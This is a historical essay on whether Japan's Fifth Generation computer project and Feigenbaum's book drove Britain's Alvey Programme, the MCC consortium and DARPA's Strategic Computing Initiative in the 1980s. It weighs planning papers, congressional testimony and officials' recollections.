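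In its statement of 28 April, the government approved the £350 million programme, with about £200 million from public funds (Hansard, 1983). The Department of Industry would pay £110 million of the public money, the research council £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, said the Japanese were making a major national initiative and Britain had to respond. But he did not rule out working with Japan on particular projects, which the Alvey report had suggested, when Lord Avebury asked about it.

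Britain's Alvey committee left the research in firms, universities and government establishments rather than copy ICOT's central laboratory, because it thought that companies would reject technology they had not invented themselves. Oakley ran a small directorate inside the Department of Industry to coordinate the work. According to one civil servant, Thatcher wanted "one man and a boy" to do the job, but Oakley quietly arranged for about thirty staff.

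The directorate committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 firms. Treleaven credits the Fifth Generation project with changing how European governments organised research, because companies and universities had previously had very little contact. The Alvey Programme brought them together on a large scale, but Europeans had begun to organise joint research through ESPRIT before the Tokyo conference.

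The commercial results are harder to judge. Keliher thought the big defence and telecommunications companies had steered the research towards their own short-term interests. Ostler, who had worked in the directorate that succeeded Alvey's, agreed that Alvey had started new projects and raised the profile of the field. He also criticised the bulk purchase of an untried GEC computer, which Oakley himself called an expensive mistake. The successor programme had less than £60 million over three years, so the national effort shrank soon after the first five years ended.

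### Feigenbaum's possible influence before the book

The book came too late to have caused either programme, but Feigenbaum had by then been promoting knowledge-based AI for well over a decade. The British phrase "intelligent knowledge based systems" describes the kind of program he was known for. Keliher notes that several prominent British AI researchers moved to DARPA-supported American centres, including Stanford, after a critical official report of 1972. Feigenbaum's ideas could easily have reached Britain through scientific contacts like these. That would make him one source of the technical agenda, but it would not mean that he persuaded British officials to enter a race. In Keliher's account, it was Michie and Kowalski who lobbied for AI, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck cited Britain as a country that was already acting.

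The most suggestive link between the book and MCC is Gordon Bell of Digital Equipment, whom the book quotes as alarmed by the Japanese plan. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory record lists him as one of the organisers of the MCC visit in 1982. Bell was therefore working with the consortium before the book came out, and he may have influenced the book as much as it influenced him. Dertouzos recalled reacting to the Japanese plan itself.

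A connection between MCC and Stanford is easier to see once the consortium was running. In 1984, when it already had its members, budget and building in Austin, MCC recruited Doug Lenat from Stanford to build Cyc, a huge store of everyday facts and assumptions meant to give computers common sense. Cyc was based on an idea Feigenbaum also held, that a program's power lies in its knowledge. MCC funded the project for at least ten years.

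## What planning papers and recollections show: the Strategic Computing Initiative

*The Fifth Generation* had a better chance of influencing DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative than either of the other two programmes. President Reagan signed the initiative's funding into law on 8 December 1983, about five months after Feigenbaum testified. But DARPA officials had been working on the idea for two years and had rewritten the case for it several times.

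Roland reconstructed this process from the agency's papers and from interviews, most of which his co-author Philip Shiman conducted. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its support. It never gave the two historians full access to its files, and they got many of their best documents from the attics and basements of former employees.

### Kahn's first proposal

Robert Kahn had run DARPA's computing office since 1979. He had won back some of the money that computer research lost in the 1970s, but he thought university laboratories could do far more than they had funds for. He also believed that chips, AI and computers with many processors were ready for rapid progress. In autumn 1981 he suggested a large new programme to Robert Cooper, an engineer who had become DARPA's director that July.

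The suggestion reached Cooper just as MITI was presenting the Fifth Generation project in Tokyo. Roland treats the timing as a coincidence. That seems right, since Kahn's technical reasons did not depend on Japan and Cooper had been asking his staff for ideas.

Japan was much more prominent in Kahn's written proposal of September 1982. He asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, on top of DARPA's existing spending on computing. The agency's whole budget in 1981 had been $576 million. He justified the request by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to outspend the United States five to one on general-purpose AI technology. The Japanese had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade, and Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He mentioned that computers had been used in recent fighting in the Middle East and the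 Falklands, but did not develop the point.

So Kahn was using the race framing inside DARPA months before the book came out. He could have heard it from Feigenbaum, who had visited ICOT that August and whose research Kahn's office funded. But Roland describes no role for Feigenbaum in the drafting, and the comparison with memory chips was already familiar in Washington.

The paper was an appendix to the computing office's budget submission, so Kahn was writing for his superiors and not yet for Congress. One of those superiors was Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and a friend of Cooper's. Kahn later recalled that DeLauer was particularly worried about the Fifth Generation project.

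### From Japan to the Soviet Union

Cooper liked the idea but wanted to know what the armed forces would get for the money. He raised it privately with influential members of Congress and their aides, who were encouraging but told him that a request of this size needed a clear, forceful proposal. Kahn was reluctant to promise particular products. He compared such a demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

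Kahn's next draft, finished in May 1983, was a compromise. He called it "Strategic Computing and Survivability", where "survivability" referred to electronics that could withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. Kahn now promised a computer assistant for pilots, a system to help commanders manage battles and an unmanned underwater vehicle.

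These changes altered the argument more than the research. Of the $689 million that Kahn wanted for the first phase, only $130.5 million, or 19 per cent, would pay for military applications. Most of the rest would still go to chips, computer designs and AI. But the Soviet threat was a much more natural reason for a defence agency to spend money than the troubles of the American computer industry. In 1970 Congress had reminded DARPA of its military purpose, and in March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for defence against Soviet missiles. Cooper claimed to have named both that plan and the Strategic Computing Initiative, and the similar names led many critics to suspect a hidden connection.

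The technical goals still reflected the Japanese project, so an official could leave Japan out of the justification and still measure the programme against it. Kahn described his programme as "a fifth generation activity". He proposed to speed up machines for logic programming from 10,000 inferences per second to 100 million by 1990, the bottom of the Japanese committee's target range. He also wanted to test the dataflow designs that interested the Japanese.

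### A plan for the armed forces and Congress

Cooper still thought the proposal would not sell. While Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, to rewrite it. She took a small team to a contractor's offices, away from the distractions of DARPA. Kahn found their version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper wanted, but only if the plan named no author.

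The resulting plan, dated 28 October 1983, reversed Kahn's reasoning. He had expected better chips to make better computers possible, then better AI, and finally military uses that nobody could yet specify. Conway's team started with the military uses and worked back to the AI, computers and chips they would require.

Each service had one main application. The army's was a robot vehicle that would cross 50 kilometres of open country, scout a target and report back. The planners estimated that its expert system would need about 6,500 rules and would have to run at 7,000 rules per second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 per second. The air force would get the pilot's assistant and the navy the battle management system.

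The plan gave generals and admirals something they could imagine using, and its dated milestones let members of Congress check on progress. Its subtitle, which began "New-Generation Computing Technology", echoed the full name of Japan's ICOT, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology.

The services may not have needed these particular machines. Cooper and DeLauer had asked the Defense Science Board to study military uses of the new computers. Its panel endorsed the applications, but two members had serious doubts. Robert Everett, who had helped build the SAGE air defence system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that the plan would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved.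 The panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

### What Cooper and Losleben remembered

Cooper told the historians in May 1994 that he had never seen the Fifth Generation project as a major threat. He thought Japan mainly wanted machines to translate languages and had chosen the wrong technical path. Kahn and others who visited the project also returned believing that Japan was well behind. Yet Cooper said of DARPA's campaign in Congress that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". He had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with legislators, and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it.

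Paul Losleben, a DARPA programme manager, said in his interview two months later that, contrary to the "party line", the Strategic Computing Initiative would never have happened without the Fifth Generation project.

Both men could be right, because Cooper was describing his own opinion and Losleben was describing the effect on the programme. Cooper could have thought the threat exaggerated and still needed it to get the money.

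These interviews may be unreliable. By 1994 the Japanese project had ended in disappointment, so it was easy for Cooper to remember that it had never frightened him. His memory of American industry was also unreliable. He recalled that computer companies had "no vision" when he and Kahn toured the country to discuss their idea, but companies were founding MCC and the Semiconductor Research Corporation at the time. Roland suspects that the companies did not want to work with the government.

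Cooper's account of his own salesmanship is easier to believe. Admitting that he frightened legislators with a threat he did not take seriously does him little credit, and officials rarely write such things down at the time. His account also has some support from the 1980s, so it is not just a product of hindsight. Roland quotes a 1987 book in which Peter Denning, a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that DARPA wanted to rebuild academic computer research and could sell it by playing on feelings about Japan and Germany catching up.

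The argument about Japan was not aimed only at Congress. Kahn made it his main argument in an internal paper of September 1982, before the agency had a programme to sell to legislators. Perhaps he took the threat seriously then and changed his mind after visiting Japan, or perhaps he expected the argument to persuade DeLauer.

Losleben's statement is harder to use as evidence. He could report what he saw colleagues do, but nobody could observe what DARPA would have done if Japan had announced nothing. His judgement is still useful because he knew the agency well and was contradicting its usual account. Neither he nor Cooper mentioned the book in the remarks that Roland quotes.

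### Did the book alarm Congress?

Roland thinks that competition from Japan was the most effective argument for the Strategic Computing Initiative in Congress, and that much of the alarm about Japan there "flowed from a book", *The Fifth Generation*. His evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

The main example is an exchange at the House Armed Services Committee in April 1983. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme in the 1984 budget year. Anthony Battista, a member of the committee's staff, told him that the administration and DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista said Japan was "invading our microelectronics industry", reminded Cooper of what had happened to American car makers, and predicted the same for computers. He recommended "a substantially higher" amount than DARPA had requested.

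Congressional aides rarely press an agency to take more money, so the exchange is strong evidence that fear of Japan helped DARPA. Roland introduces it as a sign that Congress had embraced Feigenbaum's alarm, but Feigenbaum did not testify until the end of June.

Battista could have got the argument from the book only if he saw it early. The first evidence that anyone had read it, such as McCarthy's notes for his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, dates from the summer. An advance copy might have reached Washington by April, but there is no evidence that one did.

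Roland also quotes no member of Congress who cited the book by name. The most likely place to find such a citation is the U.S. House of Representatives record of the June hearings. Cooper and Feigenbaum probably appeared there together after all, because Roland's notes cite testimony by Cooper on 29 June, on two pages within the range he gives for Feigenbaum. If so, members heard Feigenbaum's warning about Japan in the same session as testimony from Cooper, who headed an agency that was asking for money to respond to it.

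This may have helped DARPA in the months before the December vote, but the Science and Technology Committee, which held these hearings, did not control the defence budget. The Armed Services Committee had much more say over DARPA's money, and its staff had been pressing for a larger programme since April.

### Other reasons to spend the money

The Reagan administration was already looking for ways to spend more on military technology, especially technology that the Soviet Union could not match quickly. President Carter had recommended a $26.4 billion increase in the 1982 defence budget before he left office, and Reagan added another $32.6 billion. DeLauer told Cooper that the president planned to double the budget within five years. Cooper, who sat on the Pentagon's Defense Resources Board, was helping to plan the expansion. Spending $50 million on computers would take up very little of such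 a budget.

Computer scientists had their own reasons to support the programme. It brought new money and left their existing DARPA grants alone, so hardly anyone stood to lose. At a conference in 1985, David Mizell said the programme was already a success because "we've got the money". Some were sceptical of the promised applications but saw this as DARPA's problem. The leading laboratories also had very close ties to the agency. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, one of the founders of AI, said of DARPA's computing office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

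Given these pressures, DARPA would probably have expanded its computer research even without Japan. Losleben's claim is more convincing if it refers to a separate programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which was much harder to get through Congress than a gradual increase in grants.

### Feigenbaum's financial interest

Feigenbaum stood to gain from a large American programme, and companies he had helped to found did receive money from this one. In February 1984 DARPA invited proposals for work on expert systems. It received fifty, and Ronald Ohlander, the programme manager for AI, chose six after consulting a review panel. One came from Teknowledge, which Feigenbaum had set up with nineteen other computer scientists, most connected with his research project at Stanford. Its first contract was worth $1.8 million over two years. Another of the six came from Stanford.

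Conway then insisted on a second project to build a general-purpose expert system, and Ohlander gave it to IntelliCorp. The company had started in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold biologists access to a program for planning gene-cloning experiments. Feigenbaum owned a significant block of its stock and sat on its board. Sales were poor in 1983, and he suggested that the company turn to general expert-system software. He later suggested that it apply to DARPA. Its first contract was for $1.3 million, and another order brought it $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989.

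These sums were a tiny part of the programme's total budget, but they mattered to the two young companies, one of which was running out of money. Feigenbaum's stake in the companies is a reason to discount his confidence in expert systems. However, DARPA had planned to support AI before he testified, and it chose the companies only after Congress had approved the programme.

### What the programme achieved

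The Strategic Computing Initiative cost almost exactly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and did not produce the intelligent machines it had promised. DARPA cancelled the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although Carnegie Mellon continued research on self-driving vehicles. Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp built a general-purpose expert system, and DARPA had stopped funding their attempts by 1990. The speech recognition and language programs, however, met or exceeded their goals. The navy got two useful expert systems for planning, and DARPA helped make computers with many processors practical. Some people credited DART, a program for planning military transport, with repaying the whole AI budget during the 1991 Gulf War. Roland reports that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the decade, but he gives part of the credit to MCC, Microsoft and the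 entertainment industry's work on computer graphics.
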